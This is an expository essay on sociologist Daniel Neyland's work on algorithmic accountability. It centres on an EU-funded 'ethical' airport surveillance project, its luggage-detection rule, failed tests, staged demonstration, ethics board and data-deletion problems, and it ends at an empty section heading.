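# Daniel Neyland on algorithmic accountability and ethics in design

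## Daniel Neyland's research and the airport surveillance project

Daniel Neyland is a sociologist at the University of Bristol who studies governance, accountability and ethics in science, technology and organisations. His work on algorithms draws mostly on three years he spent inside a European project that tried to build an "ethical" video surveillance system for airports and railway stations. An algorithm here means a set of ordered steps for a computer to carry out. In Neyland's main case, the steps are IF-THEN rules, which tell the computer what to do if a condition holds.

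Neyland draws three claims from the project. The first is that algorithms have no power of their own, and that their apparent power is an effect that people, software, cameras, money and much else produce together. The second is that publishing an algorithm does not make it accountable. Neyland prints the surveillance system's central rule in full, but a reader who has studied it still knows very little about what would happen to a traveller in a departure hall. The third concerns accountability itself, which means being open to questions from others and having to answer them. Neyland holds that designers and outsiders have to work it out while the system is still taking shape, because by the time the consequences are clear, the designers will already have made most of the decisions that matter.

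The claim about design is more guarded than a recommendation of ethics by design, the attempt to meet ethical aims through the decisions engineers make while building a system. Neyland observed one such attempt closely, was partly responsible for it, and wrote at length about its problems.

### Career and main works

Neyland has mostly studied unglamorous subjects. His University of Bristol profile, *Professor Daniel Neyland*, lists cement, waste, parking, signposts, malaria vaccines and speeding drivers alongside algorithms. In *Mundane Governance*, Woolgar and Neyland (2013) wrote about speed cameras, airport security and recycling bins with microchips that weigh a household's rubbish, all of which had provoked public anger.

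*Bearing Account-able Witness to the Ethical Algorithmic System* (Neyland, 2016) describes the surveillance project and the effort to open it to questions. *Algorithmic IF…THEN rules and the conditions and consequences of power* (Neyland and Möllers, 2016) compares it with a second project, which Norma Möllers had followed for three years. The German government funded that project, whose software was supposed to spot dangerous behaviour on video. Neyland and Möllers use the comparison to argue that power comes from association, the French sociologist Bruno Latour's term for the linking of people, things, rules and resources that together produce an effect. Neyland's book *The Everyday Life of an Algorithm* (2019) follows the airport system from early experiments, through deletion and public demonstrations, to the search for customers. Neyland and Semire Yekta published a study of online fraud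 detection in 2024.

The two 2016 articles and the book draw on the same fieldwork, and long passages of the article on ethics reappear in the book almost word for word. The three publications therefore count as one body of evidence, and Möllers's German project adds a second case.

Neyland was Professor of Sociology at Goldsmiths, University of London, when the book appeared. In early 2022 he began working with the Bristol Digital Futures Institute, which brings social and technical researchers together. The University of Bristol announced his appointment as the institute's Co-Director that December in *BDFI welcomes new Co-Director* (2022). He is now Professor of Digital Futures in Bristol's business school and the institute's academic co-director. From December 2025 to August 2026 he led a project on a best-practice tool for AI development.

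### Accountable and account-able

Neyland works in science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make and use science and technology. Researchers in this field look at the relations around a machine, such as who designed it, what it runs on and who has to act on its output. They tend to distrust the idea that a machine has a fixed character that explains its effects. Neyland's method is ethnography, which involves observing people at work closely and over a long period, often while taking part. In the surveillance project, this included sitting in meetings where computer scientists projected a diagram of the system onto a screen and redrew it as the others talked.

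Neyland takes the term "account-able", hyphenated, from ethnomethodology, a line of research begun by the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel. Garfinkel studied the methods people use to make their actions understandable to one another. An action is account-able when competent people in the setting can observe it, report it and make sense of it. For Garfinkel, this is part of the action itself rather than later commentary on it, because people use the same methods to do a thing competently and to make it recognisable as that thing.

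A speeding case shows both senses of "accountable". A driver stopped by the police is accountable in the ordinary sense, since a court can ask how fast the car was going and the driver has to answer. But the court needs answers in a form it can use. Neyland discusses a study of American speeding cases by the sociologist Melvin Pollner, who pointed out that a court cannot accept that one car was travelling at both 30 and 60 miles an hour at the same moment. If the police say 60 and the driver says 30, the evidence has to end up supporting one of the two. Somebody selects what will count and dismisses the rest, which produces a speed that everyone in the room can treat as a fact. The hyphenated term, "account-able", refers to this work of producing a recognisable fact.

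The designers of the airport system wanted similar work from software. It had to turn a stream of pixels into something an operator would recognise as "abandoned luggage" and could act on. Neyland calls these sense-making practices the system's account-able order. The plan was to study that order in detail and present it to an ethics board, an outside panel that could ask questions on behalf of the people in front of the cameras. The hyphen distinguishes this order from accountability in the usual sense, because a system may issue alerts that every operator understands and still leave a passenger with nobody to question about them.

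### The project and its three aims

Neyland, who had already written about surveillance, received an e-mail inviting him to join a project to develop a new "algorithmic", "smart" and "ethical" video system. The project won €2.8 million from the European Union's Seventh Framework Programme for research. A Spanish consultancy managed the work. The other partners were a large technology firm, two teams of university computer scientists (one British, one Polish), a company that runs two large city airports, and a state railway. The airport company and the railway provided sites for developing and testing the system.

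These partners asked for anonymity, so they have invented names in print, such as SkyPort for the airport company and StateTrack for the railway. The project itself is publicly documented under its official name, ADDPRIV, which McCarthy, O'Mahony and Neyland (2014) use in *Report assessing the likely impact of this system on end user organisations*, written for the project. It ran from February 2011 to March 2014, according to Cyberwatching.eu, an EU-funded website. The project's *Final Report Summary*, published on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, places the trials at Milan's Linate airport and at Villaverde Alto, a commuter station in Madrid.

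The coordinator had written three ethical aims into the bid:

- The system would show operators less, by putting only "relevant" images in front of them.
- It would automatically delete the vast majority of the footage, perhaps 95%, as irrelevant.
- It would need no new algorithms and no new surveillance networks. The team would reuse software that the two universities already had and run it on cameras already in place.

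The project's aims were based on the idea that surveillance cameras record almost nothing of interest. According to an estimate on CORDIS, less than 1% of stored footage helps to prevent, detect or prosecute crime. The project's objective, as recorded there, is therefore to limit both the viewing and the storage of material about law-abiding citizens. Neither the 95% nor the 1% is a measurement, but the reasoning is plausible, since keeping footage that nobody needs exposes people for no benefit.

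The aim of developing no new algorithms conflicts with the official closing report, which states that the project "required the development of novel algorithms". The conflict can be partly resolved. The event-detection software came from an earlier EU project called INDECT, and the team put "big efforts" into adapting it. Much of the development that the report describes as new was for a different task, following a person from one camera to the next. Even so, the computer scientists had at first talked of "dropping" finished algorithms into the system, which proved far too optimistic.

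Neyland was to oversee the ethics of the technology and assess it at least partly independently. The project paid for this work, but the team was not to shape the results. Neyland argued that nobody could easily say at the outset, or entirely from outside, what the ethics of such an algorithm would be, so it made more sense to stay with the developers for three years and raise questions as they came up. The partners liked the idea but wondered how one person could be inside the project and also judge it from outside. The ethics board, whose members were outside the project, was part of the answer. Neyland was observer, participant and assessor at the same time, which gave him unusual access but also makes his account hard to check against anyone else's.

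### How the system handled an abandoned bag

The airport company, the railway and the computer scientists chose three kinds of event for the software to detect: people moving against the permitted direction, people entering forbidden areas, and abandoned luggage. The two transport firms said that accident and crime statistics had guided the choice. Neyland uses the luggage example most. The intended sequence for detecting it, described below, later failed in a test at the airport.

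The computer scientists first make a digital map of the fixed features of the empty site. Once the cameras are running, the software compares the incoming pictures with this map and ignores whatever matches. This standard technique in video analysis is called background subtraction. It takes a lot of computing, most of it done once, in advance. However, somebody has to update the map whenever the site changes. During the project, one shop altered its front and the airport rearranged the entry to its security area.

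Pictures from the cameras first passed through a component called a media proxy. The old and new cameras delivered different numbers of images per second, so the proxy had to even out the flow before the rest of the system could use the images.

Suppose a traveller wheels a suitcase into the hall. Neither is on the map, so the software marks both for classification. It analyses the edges of each shape using 200 points and compares the result with models that the computer scientists have built in advance for people, luggage, cleaners' trolleys, signposts and other objects. It then assigns a provisional label, "human-shaped object" or "luggage-shaped object". The label describes only rough size and shape and does not identify the traveller, because the team had ruled out recognising people by face, iris or walk. Those methods needed too much processing, and for reliable results people would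 have had to stand still for a few seconds in a controlled space, which no airport wants.

Next the software draws a bounding box, a rectangle around the object, and attaches data on the object's dimensions, direction and speed, and on which camera shows it. The system tracks the box to tell whether the object is moving or still. This is enough to detect someone walking the wrong way or into a forbidden area. It is too coarse for luggage, where the system has to detect the moment a person and a bag separate, so the team added a pixel mask, an outline close to the object's actual shape. The mask is more precise but takes more time and processing power.

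Only at this point does the IF-THEN rule come into play. Neyland and Möllers print it in full. With a distance threshold of 10 metres and a time threshold of 60 seconds, it amounts to this:

| IF | THEN the system registers |
|---|---|
| a new object appears on screen, belongs to the class "luggage" and has separated from a person | left luggage |
| a new object appears on screen and lies inside the watched area | a left object inside the area |
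| the person is more than 10 metres from the luggage | a person away from the luggage |
| the person stays away for more than 60 seconds | luggage still unattended |
| all four of these results hold | abandoned luggage, and an alarm |

A traveller who leaves a suitcase by a seat and queues for coffee 8 metres away can stay there for ten minutes without triggering an alarm. At 15 metres, the same traveller has one minute. People choose these thresholds, and Neyland's 2016 article also mentions 2 metres and 10 seconds, which would trigger an alarm almost at once in this example. Lower thresholds produce more alerts about people who have merely stepped aside, while higher ones leave a dangerous bag standing for longer. The rule does not refer to danger or intention, and it applies to whatever the software has already classified as "luggage" and "person", rightly or wrongly.

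When all the conditions hold, the system sends an alert to the control room. Operators were used to a bank of monitors showing continuous pictures. The new interface had only lines of text and no general picture, which was how the designers tried to meet the aim of showing less. An operator who clicks on a line sees the few seconds of video behind the alert, with the suspect bag marked in red. The operator then decides whether to respond, for example by sending security staff to the departure lounge, or to ignore the alert. The system keeps footage the operator tags as relevant and sends footage tagged as irrelevant for deletion.

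The closing report on CORDIS nevertheless describes "an objective system where decisions are placed on technology, rather than human". It presents this as a remedy for prejudice, citing control-room studies in which operators watched minorities more closely for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. Automatic selection might well reduce that, since operators would no longer choose whom to watch from a wall of screens. But according to the same report, an operator confirms whether the marked footage matters before the system deletes the rest. People also chose the events, built the models and set the 10 metres and the 60 seconds.

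## Whether algorithms have power of their own

Neyland's first claim opposes a large body of writing that treats algorithms as powerful in themselves. The sociologist Scott Lash (2007), in *Power after Hegemony*, wrote that "power is increasingly in the algorithm". The geographer Rob Kitchin (2014) explains Lash's reasoning in *Thinking critically about and researching algorithms*. By his account, Lash adds the "generative" rules inside software to two familiar kinds of rule. Constitutive rules, such as those of chess, make an activity what it is, while regulative rules, such as speed limits, govern something people would do anyway. People know when they are playing chess or passing a speed sign, but they do not encounter generative rules in that way, because the code compresses and hides them. A single generative rule can still produce a great variety of outcomes, and Lash sees these rules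 as a route for capitalist power.

David Beer, another sociologist, argued in 2009 that algorithms "impact directly on individual lives". *The social power of algorithms* (Beer, 2017) describes how this might happen. Algorithms classify, sort and rank, often with little or no human intervention, and so affect what people see and how organisations treat them. Beer adds that the word "algorithm" is itself persuasive, because people tend to regard algorithmic decisions as neutral and efficient, which helps to justify introducing more of them. The official report on the airport project, with its promise of an "objective system", is a good example.

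Farrell and Fourcade (2023) compare computation with bureaucracy because both make possible "the power to classify". Bureaucrats classified with filing cabinets and memorandums, while large companies, often close to monopolies, now use software.

The airport system is a strong example for this view. If it had gone into use, the same rule of 10 metres and 60 seconds would have applied to every traveller, and few of them would have known. The operators could have ignored an alert they thought foolish. But their new screen had no general picture of the terminal, so they could not have noticed a bag that set off no alert, and the rule would have determined which bags they could judge.

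### Power as something people and things achieve

Neyland and Möllers object to moving straight from a rule to its consequences. On the view they criticise, power is an unequal ability to cause consequences for others, and the algorithm has more of it than the traveller. They agree that the outcome is unequal, since a surveillance system draws attention to one person but not the next. But they argue that this inequality needs explaining, and that calling the algorithm powerful does not explain it.

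They take this approach from Latour (1986), who in *The power of associations* contrasted a sociology that starts from a given social structure, in which power is exerted, with one that starts from associations. In the second approach, an army officer who gives an order has only spoken. The order takes effect only if other people carry it out, each for their own reasons, and the officer's power is the result of what they do.

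An IF-THEN rule is in much the same position as the officer. The IF part needs a map of the empty hall, models of people and luggage, steady cameras and software that can follow an object from one frame to the next. The THEN part needs an operator who receives the alert and acts on it. Neyland and Möllers call these supports "associational dependencies". Any of them can fail, and the designers may then repair it or rewrite the rule to suit what they can manage.

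In the book, Neyland separates two ideas of power. In the traditional one, somebody or something holds power and uses it to shape what happens. The other comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, for whom nobody in particular holds power and people exercise it through the relations between them. Neyland thinks the traditional idea is unlikely to fit the luggage rule, which won't act on its own. But the rule has requirements, and a researcher could trace how software, equipment and staff come to meet them. Neyland allows that Foucault's idea might be useful for that. The claim that algorithms have no power of their own therefore applies only to power as a possession.

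### The six-hour test

Most of the evidence comes from breakdowns. Neyland and Möllers sought these out because a breakdown forces everyone in a project to examine connections they could otherwise take for granted.

The largest breakdown came when the team tried to show the airport's operators that the new system was at least as good as the existing one. The operators normally scanned their monitors for objects that looked out of place, and they estimated they found about one suspect item an hour. The computer scientists therefore expected about six alerts when they ran their software for six hours on live pictures from the airport's cameras. Ordinary surveillance continued during the test, and airport security did not depend on the result.

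The software flagged 2,654 items, roughly one every eight seconds. That was too many for anyone to check, so no control room could have used the system in that state. The operators arrived as the team was compiling the results, and the team had to give the figure to their manager. The computer scientists assumed that around 2,648 of the alerts were false positives, or alerts about something that is not there. They got that number by subtracting six, the operators' estimate of how many real cases to expect. The test therefore does not provide a proper error rate or show how many abandoned bags the software missed.

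The computer scientists later looked at a random sample of the alerts. The "abandoned luggage" included shiny surfaces, pieces of wall, two people hugging and a passenger reading the departures board. They put much of this down to the building and its cameras:

- Some cameras hung too low to see through a crowd.
- Changing light threw shadows in different directions, which altered the apparent edges of objects and so upset both their classification and their tracking.
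- The floor was of different materials in different parts of the terminal, so an object that stood out clearly in one place might not do so in another.

In one image the software failed to distinguish a person's body from the background and detected only the head. It classified the head as a complete person, small and therefore far away, and so placed that person inside a forbidden area. The error with the wall is harder to explain, because the wall was a fixed feature of the terminal that should have been on the map and been ignored by the software. The project never resolved some of these errors.

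The IF-THEN rule can work exactly as written and still raise an absurd alarm if the software has already labelled a piece of wall "luggage" and somebody near it "person". This is good evidence that the rule cannot produce a sensible result alone, but weaker evidence about whether it has power, since a system can be wrong and still cause people a great deal of trouble. The airport system did not cause such trouble, because the ordinary surveillance was still running and nobody had to act on the alerts.

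### Making the airport fit the software

By then the team was only weeks away from demonstrating the system to its European funders. At an awkward meeting, a computer scientist suggested using recorded data. Nobody replied. The same person then asked the project coordinator, "do you want to tell the truth?" After another silence, the coordinator set out a plan to use recordings for the railway station and a live test for the airport. For the station, the team would record the system's responses as well as the video. The computer scientists could then keep recording until they got the responses they wanted, and leave out the errors.

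A live test at the airport needed more preparation. The team chose late morning or early afternoon, when fewer passengers would walk between the camera and the bag. They looked for places towards the rear of the terminal, away from natural light, with non-reflective grey tiles. One computer scientist thought a colourful bag would contrast better with the background, so the team wrapped one in paper. This made no difference, but the exact position of the bag did. In one small area the software could reliably recognise the person and the luggage, detect that they had separated and issue an alert. An airport employee was to play the forgetful traveller, and at first the computer scientists had to telephone instructions on where to place the bag. After two days of rehearsal the employee could leave it in the right spot without help.

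Neyland pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with accountability and transparency. The team agreed to tell the funders that the traveller was an airport employee who was only pretending to abandon the bag, and to give the employee instructions openly. On the day, the system detected the bag.

Neyland and Möllers call this a "contained effect", meaning that the team had turned a small part of the airport into something like a laboratory. The contrast with the six-hour test is their best evidence. The result went from useless to correct, yet they report no change to the rule, only to the crowd, the floor, the light and the position of the bag. This was not a controlled experiment, and one rehearsed success is very little evidence, but it is hard to credit that success to the rule alone.

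The team was also ready to explain any failure elsewhere by pointing to existing terminals' low ceilings, poor lighting, unsuitable floors and old cameras. For the software to work in general, other airports would have had to become more like that one corner. This might lend some support to Lash's side, because if an airport did replace its floors and lights to suit the software, it would be odd to say that the software had no influence.

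A more recent case, behaviour-recognition technology in Hamburg, resembles the staging. Philipp Knopp examines it in *Data Sacrifices and Purification* and argues that even experiments with "good" surveillance require people to give up data, and that the experimenters justify this by purifying the technology, both technically and in how they talk about it.

### "Dangerous" behaviour in the German project

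The project that Möllers followed was more ambitious. Its software was supposed to recognise "dangerous" situations as they happened and alert operators, who would no longer have to watch their screens all the time. The funders hoped for earlier intervention and lower staff costs. Computer scientists, geoscientists and legal scholars worked on the project with police officers, a consultancy and an IT company.

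The police officers could not define "dangerous" in terms a computer could use. Two people walking towards each other might be about to trade drugs or have a chat, and their paths across the floor would look the same. The officers could often tell the difference from experience but could not turn that experience into explicit rules. This left the researchers with more say over the definition than they wanted, and they did not want to be responsible for wrong decisions.

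So they decided instead that the software would learn from the video how most people moved through a space and treat a marked departure from that pattern as suspicious. The camera would then zoom in on the person, and the operators would receive an alarm with live pictures. The software would therefore treat a pickpocket who kept pace with the crowd as normal, and it might flag a lost visitor who kept doubling back.

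The redefinition supports Neyland and Möllers, because the line between normal and suspicious came out of a failed attempt to write down what police officers know. The researchers also had to balance the government's commission against their own research and careers, as Möllers describes in *The Mundane Politics of 'Security Research'*. But the episode supports the opposing view too, because once the researchers had built their substitute for danger into the software, it would apply to everyone who walked past, whether or not they knew about the compromise.

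The equipment caused further trouble. The project had no airport or station of its own, so the teams had to move everything and set it up again at each site. In the hall where they planned a demonstration, they were allowed to attach the cameras to the columns only with string, with foam in between to protect the columns. The cameras vibrated, and the software registered this as movement in the hall and tried to track every pixel. Then, a few days before the event, construction workers changed the pattern of the floor tiles.

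The demonstration was meant to show the system detecting the theft of a painting. A professor volunteered as the thief and took the picture from its easel while police officers, industry representatives and funders watched the screen, but no alarm appeared. One of the researchers joked that the audience had seen "work in progress". The team later suggested that an error as small as a missing hyphen could have caused the failure, because it would make the analysis software's message unreadable to the program that displayed the alarms. If so, the analysis software may have detected the theft correctly but to no effect.

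### Objections and replies

An obvious objection is that algorithms have real consequences wherever their power comes from. If security staff question a traveller because of a shadow on the floor, the traveller is affected even if the algorithm did not produce the alert alone. Neyland and Möllers accept this. They say that their approach still recognises the consequences of algorithmic systems, but that researchers should look more widely for the causes. Beer has moved towards their position, admitting that the title *The social power of algorithms* wrongly suggests that algorithms hold power. Kitchin, too, places algorithms in a wider network and notes that poor data, coding errors and inventive users can all change their effects.

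The remaining disagreement is about how much each part matters. Kitchin regards the algorithm as one element among many, but also, together with data, as a crucial one that the others support. Neyland and Möllers offer no way of ranking the parts. That is a weakness, because a floor tile affects one corner of a terminal, whereas cutting the time threshold from 60 seconds to 10 affects every traveller. *What has become of critique* makes a broader complaint about Latour's approach, actor-network theory. It argues that the theory is poorly suited to studying social structures because it treats people and things on equal terms, and that a more straightforward realism would be better at examining the centres of power.

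The choice of cases is another problem. Both projects were building prototypes, which often fail, so they were bound to make algorithms look dependent and fragile. Neyland and Möllers partly concede this in a footnote, where they ask what form trouble takes in systems that people accept as working. Donatz-Fest (2025) offers part of an answer in *Values?*, which studied MONOcam, an AI camera system that the Dutch police were already using. Officers renegotiated in daily practice the public values that its designers had tried to protect, so an algorithm's surroundings evidently still matter after the prototype stage. But when the maps are accurate and the cameras steady, the supporting work becomes routine and the rule applies to thousands of people without trouble. Lash's description fits that situation much better than it fits the six-hour test, and neither project reached that stage.

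Treating an alarm as the joint effect of software, cameras, lighting, staff and funding also raises a worry about responsibility, because everyone involved can blame somebody else. Both projects give some reason to take this worry seriously. The German researchers changed their definition partly to avoid answering for wrong decisions, and Neyland suspects that the silences in the airport team's meeting had to do with a disagreement over who was responsible for the test results. But saying that the algorithm has the power is no safer, since everyone can then blame the algorithm. Tracing the associations at least identifies people who made choices, such as whoever set the thresholds or accepted the camera positions, though it does not settle which of them should answer to the traveller.

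AI agents, which Neyland's fieldwork could not have included, may be the hardest case for the argument. These systems carry out long tasks by choosing their own steps. An agent may be given a piece of software to write or repair, work on it for a long time and finish without help. The luggage rule could only contribute to an alarm, and people still had to arrange by telephone for the bag to be moved. Neyland does not make this comparison himself.

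Neyland and Möllers's argument can account for this up to a point, since people still choose the agent's task, provide the computers and decide what to do with the results. But human researchers also need computers, money and colleagues, and people do not usually conclude that researchers have no power of their own. Latour might well say that they should, since the argument about the officer applies to everybody. In that case the argument gives no special reason to think algorithms weak. It also leaves out a difference that matters in practice. People had made almost every choice behind the luggage alarm before the software ran, while an agent makes many choices after people have handed over the task.

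## Building ethics into a system during its design

When Neyland joined the airport project, the two standard ways of assessing its ethics were consequentialism, which judges a technology by its effects, and deontology, which judges it against principles, for example that nobody should store pictures of people without a good reason. *Bearing Account-able Witness to the Ethical Algorithmic System* explains that Neyland set both aside because each seemed to require a technology with fixed features and a known future, and nobody had yet tested this one.

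Waiting for consequences would also have meant waiting until the engineers had made most of their decisions. The same concern lies behind privacy by design, the idea that engineers should build privacy protections into a technology instead of adding them afterwards. Principles could be used from the start, but Neyland found them hard to apply to an unfinished system. For instance, the decision to issue alerts about abandoned luggage did not clearly follow or break a principle, and its effects would depend on distances, times and screens that the team had not yet settled.

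This reasoning is a stronger objection to a single, final verdict than to either school of ethics. A consequentialist can estimate likely effects at each stage and revise the estimate as the design changes. Neyland also still relied on principles, since people kept judging the system against the project's three aims (show operators less, store less, develop no new algorithms). He changed how often they did so and how much they knew about the system when they did.

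### The ethics board

Neyland's alternative was a cycle that ran alongside the engineering:

1. Neyland followed the design meetings and tests to work out the system's account-able order, meaning how the software and the operators together would make sense of a hall or a platform.
2. Neyland presented this to the ethics board, whose members also saw demonstrations of the technology.
3. The board asked questions, and the project published them in the minutes.
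4. Neyland took the questions back to the engineers, who could alter the design in response.
5. The board discussed the responses at its next meeting, along with whatever else had changed in the meantime.

The repetition mattered because any one description of the system soon went out of date. In an early phase of testing, none of the components would work together, and one partner turned out to be using obsolete protocols. Trying to fix this took 114 e-mails and four long conference calls in March 2013 alone. In the busiest periods, Neyland struggled to say what the "order" of the system was, because even basic features, such as which components exchanged data, kept changing.

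The board had seven members: a Member of the European Parliament who was working on the new EU data protection regulation, officials from two national data protection authorities, two academics who specialised in privacy, and two members of civil liberties groups. They met three times, starting about ten months into the project.

At that first meeting, one of the academics said that an abstract account was not enough for an ethical judgement and that Neyland's description of how the system would work gave a closer understanding. The data protection officials asked whether the system needed more prior data than existing surveillance did, whether it profiled people, and how long it would keep a suspect's features identifiable. An engineer can act on such questions more easily than on a general demand to respect privacy. The computer scientists made sure that nobody could load data about a person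 in advance, such as body measurements that would let the system track them, and that the system would delete its metadata (its records of each object's size, speed and time of appearance) along with the video, so that it could not profile individuals or keep suspects tagged.

These changes are the best evidence that the method worked, though it is hard to tell how far the board caused them. Neyland does not describe an earlier version of the system that could load personal data, so the question may have prevented such a feature rather than removed one. Deleting metadata also followed from the project's own aim of storing less.

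Board members wanted different things from their access. The data protection officials hoped to "shape the project". A civil liberties representative worried that surveillance would become harder to resist legitimately as it became less visible. The design changes served the officials' aims better than the representative's, because they made the system less intrusive and therefore easier to accept.

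### Who left the bag?

The team had aimed to show operators less, but when the operators and their managers saw the new interface, with its lines of text and few seconds of video, a picture of an abandoned bag was not enough for them. They also needed to know who had left it, when, and where that person had gone. The British computer scientists had been working on software for this in an earlier project, and the team added it to the system as "route reconstruction".

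Suppose the system raises an alert about a bag under camera 18. Its database holds the most popular routes through the terminal and the average walking time between cameras. Say that most people who reach camera 18 passed camera 17 about 40 seconds earlier. The software adjusts this time for the walking speed of the bag's owner, works out when the owner should have passed camera 17, and searches that stretch of video for a bounding box of the same dimensions. To compare the two boxes, it converts pixels into centimetres using measurements of the real space and the position, angle and zoom of each camera. If nothing matches, it tries other routes.

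The operator receives the possible matches, which the computer scientists called "children" of the first image, and tags each as relevant or irrelevant until the owner's path is clear. The software can also search forwards from the moment the owner walked away. The computer scientists called the resulting string of clips a "sausage" of data.

The operators' request was reasonable, since security staff can do little with a picture of a bag without its owner. But it changed the kind of surveillance involved. The original software detected events, while the extended system could trace one person's path through the building, using the recorded movements of many other people. Box dimensions are also a crude way to tell people apart. The software could easily confuse two travellers of similar build who walked at the same pace, and the operator would have to notice the mistake.

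The board asked how many possible routes, with all their metadata, the software could produce while still meeting the aim of reducing data. The aim was partly at fault because it concerned the quantity of footage, and a "sausage" contains little footage. An operator might see far fewer images than before and still learn much more about one traveller.

In a footnote to the 2016 article, Neyland cites Bob Anderson and Wes Sharrock's warning, in their 2013 paper *Ethical Algorithms*, against assuming that design decisions fix an algorithm's ethics. For example, the designers removed the general picture from the interface to limit what operators saw, but within the same project its text alerts became the starting point for following people from camera to camera. After the project ended and the ethics board stopped meeting, a buyer could change the system again, perhaps by keeping footage for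 longer or marking more areas as forbidden.

### Deleting footage and proving it

The team also had to decide what would count as deletion. The computer scientists explained to their partners that most methods either leave traces that someone could use to recover the data or only remove the user's route to it. The computer scientists were content with the simple, standard method. The coordinator and the ethics board wanted something more thorough, for different reasons, so the coordinator chose to store the footage on solid-state drives and have the system overwrite it automatically.

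The coordinator was thinking partly of EU law. The EU was revising its data protection rules to include a "right to be forgotten", which would let people have their data deleted once nobody needed it for a legitimate purpose. An EU working party on data protection had also proposed that organisations should be able to demonstrate their compliance on request. Neyland says the coordinator saw a market in this, because organisations would have to delete data and prove they had done so.

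Neyland, who had studied data protection law in the participating countries, suggested that the system delete all irrelevant footage and metadata every 24 hours, in line with Italian principles. The team initially adopted this limit for its tests.

The erasing software had three parts. A scheduler listed the footage due for deletion, with each file's path and start and end times. An "agent" overwrote the data and checked the result against the scheduler's list. A log generator then recorded the file names, the time taken and the method used. A human administrator could read this log and compare the amount deleted with the amount of video that passed through the system in an average day.

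In live tests at the airport, the software failed to collect all the frames and metadata, and it left some files behind. The team could not explain these files, which Neyland calls orphans. Partial failures kept appearing in the log. The computer scientists could still delete everything by the ordinary, insecure method, or corrupt the data by hand, but they never got secure automatic deletion to work fully.

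Even a log with no failures could show only that the software had overwritten everything on its list. If the list was incomplete, the log might not show what was missing. Comparing the total with a daily average is only a rough check, since the normal variation between busy and quiet days would hide a few stray frames. A more detailed log would itself preserve some information about what had been deleted. Neyland takes up this puzzle about deletion in *Something and Nothing*, an article from the same three-year study.

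False positives made the problem worse because the alerts also determined which footage the system kept. In normal use, each of the thousands of mistaken alerts in the six-hour test would have saved a clip of something harmless until an operator dismissed the alert.

The log was still useful for accountability because it gave the project a regular record of its own failure, and the board could ask whether a system that left orphan files had met its aim of storing less.

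### How much an algorithm can "learn" before it is new

The promise to develop no new algorithms also became hard to keep. Both groups of computer scientists acknowledged that their software first had to "learn" each site, which meant running it on video for tens of hours while they reviewed its errors. When it kept classifying glare on the airport floor as luggage, they had to develop the code further. Neyland told the board that "learning" consisted of this work. By that description, the programmers deserve most of the credit. The work also raised the question of how much an algorithm could change before it counted as new, which no single meeting resolved.

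Novelty is a poor measure of what people fear from surveillance, which was part of the difficulty. Correcting for glare changes the code but gives the system no new way to watch travellers. Route reconstruction did add a new way to watch them, but its developers were already working on the software before they proposed it. A strict ban on new algorithms might therefore have stopped the harmless change and allowed the more worrying one.

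### Selling the ethical aims

The coordinator had joined the project partly in the hope of selling an ethical surveillance system. After the problems with alerts and deletion, it could hardly rely on the system's performance to sell it. In the book's final chapter, *Market Value and the Everyday Life of the Algorithm*, Neyland (2019) describes how the coordinator instead wrote the Exploitation Report, a document for potential investors that presented the project as a response to a growing market.

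The document divided the world into regions and types of customer and gave growth rates for them, taken from online sources and expensive industry reports. It put growth in the video surveillance analysis market at 15.6% a year between 2010 and 2016. Canada and Europe looked more attractive than the United States because of their growing concern with privacy. The document listed transport firms, which made up 11% of the video surveillance market, as customers who might care about privacy, although the two transport firms in the project seemed to be losing interest in it. The coordinator also listed 44 competitors and asserted that none could offer anything as sophisticated.

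Deletion supported this argument because it would help customers comply with privacy rules and save them money on storage. The document left out the technical failures.

The project's commercial motive is not a reason to distrust its ethical aims. That motive was one reason the project attempted thorough deletion when an easier method was available, and it may protect privacy more reliably than goodwill does. A more serious problem is that the Exploitation Report omitted the system's trouble with deletion. The ethics board was discussing orphan files, but an investor who relied on the report would not have known about the problem. The project had made itself answerable to the board, but it was much less open with investors, whose money would decide the system's future.

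### Impartiality and distributed witnessing

One of the data protection officials asked about Neyland's role: "How can he ensure he remains impartial?" The question was fair, because the project paid for Neyland's work, and he had proposed the 24-hour limit and also reported to the board on how the system met its aims. The board relied heavily on these reports and wanted an expert view of whether the system was succeeding, but Neyland preferred to offer a partial account. He recognised the risk of steering the board towards a verdict of success or failure.

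Neyland responded by bringing as much as possible to the meetings. Besides Neyland's own account, the board could draw on the computer scientists, the airport and railway partners, the developing technology, and system records such as the deletion logs. Neyland calls this distributed witnessing, meaning that accountability is spread over many people, records and meetings, with no single expert verdict. The sociologist Harry Collins used the phrase briefly in 1987, but Neyland gives it this meaning.

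Distributed witnessing responds well to the worry that the board depended on one person's word. The deletion log, for example, recorded failures regardless of what Neyland thought of the project. It does less to resolve the worry about independence, because the other witnesses mostly came from inside the project too, and many of them had more reason than Neyland to want it to succeed. An engineer hired by the board to run separate tests would have added a degree of independence that another project member could not.

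Distributed witnessing also leaves nobody responsible for a conclusion. Neyland says that how far the project achieved its ethical aims was "not straightforward to assess". That is honest about a prototype that kept changing, but a traveller in front of the cameras could reasonably want somebody to decide whether it met those aims. Neyland doesn't mention the board having any power to halt the work if its members disliked the answers they received. Distributed witnessing therefore led to better questions and some changes to the design, but it was not enough to certify the system as ethical.

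Neyland acknowledges that running the ethics board was a significant task in itself and took resources, time and effort. The method also depended on a researcher following a single prototype for three years, which few companies could afford.

### The AI Development Best Practice Tool

Neyland's recent project on a tool for AI developers, which ended in August 2026, might eventually offer a cheaper option. An award from SPRITE+, listed on the University of Bristol's *Sprite + award* page, supported the project. The University of Manchester describes SPRITE+ as a network connecting people in research, business and policy who work on digital trust, identity, privacy and security.

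Responsible AI UK's *Transparency Regulation Toolkits for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* traces the idea for the best practice tool to a 2025 project led by John Downer at Bristol. Neyland was not a member of Downer's team, which produced a toolkit to help small and medium-sized firms comply with British and European rules on AI transparency. Feedback from firms that tried the toolkit changed the team's thinking. Peter Winter, a Bristol researcher on the project, then joined Marie Oldfield of Oldfield Consultancy to develop the tool, a "standards-based software pipeline". Responsible AI UK says that the UK government and the Institute of Science and Technology had already ratified the tool, and that the team was looking for money to build a prototype and test it with small firms.

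Neyland's award has produced no published results so far. Winter is a co-investigator on a related University of Bristol project, *The AI Development Best Practice Pipeline Tool*, which runs until 31 December 2026 and also has no listed outputs. The recent publications on Neyland's University of Bristol profile cover other subjects, such as online fraud detection and the assessment of British research. So there is no evidence yet that the tool changes what developers build.

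Software that many firms can use would cost each of them far less than an ethnographer and an ethics board. But if the software turns out to be a fixed series of checks, it will have the drawback Neyland saw in fixed principles, because somebody will have written the checks before knowing what the developers would make.

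## Transparency, audits and fairness measures

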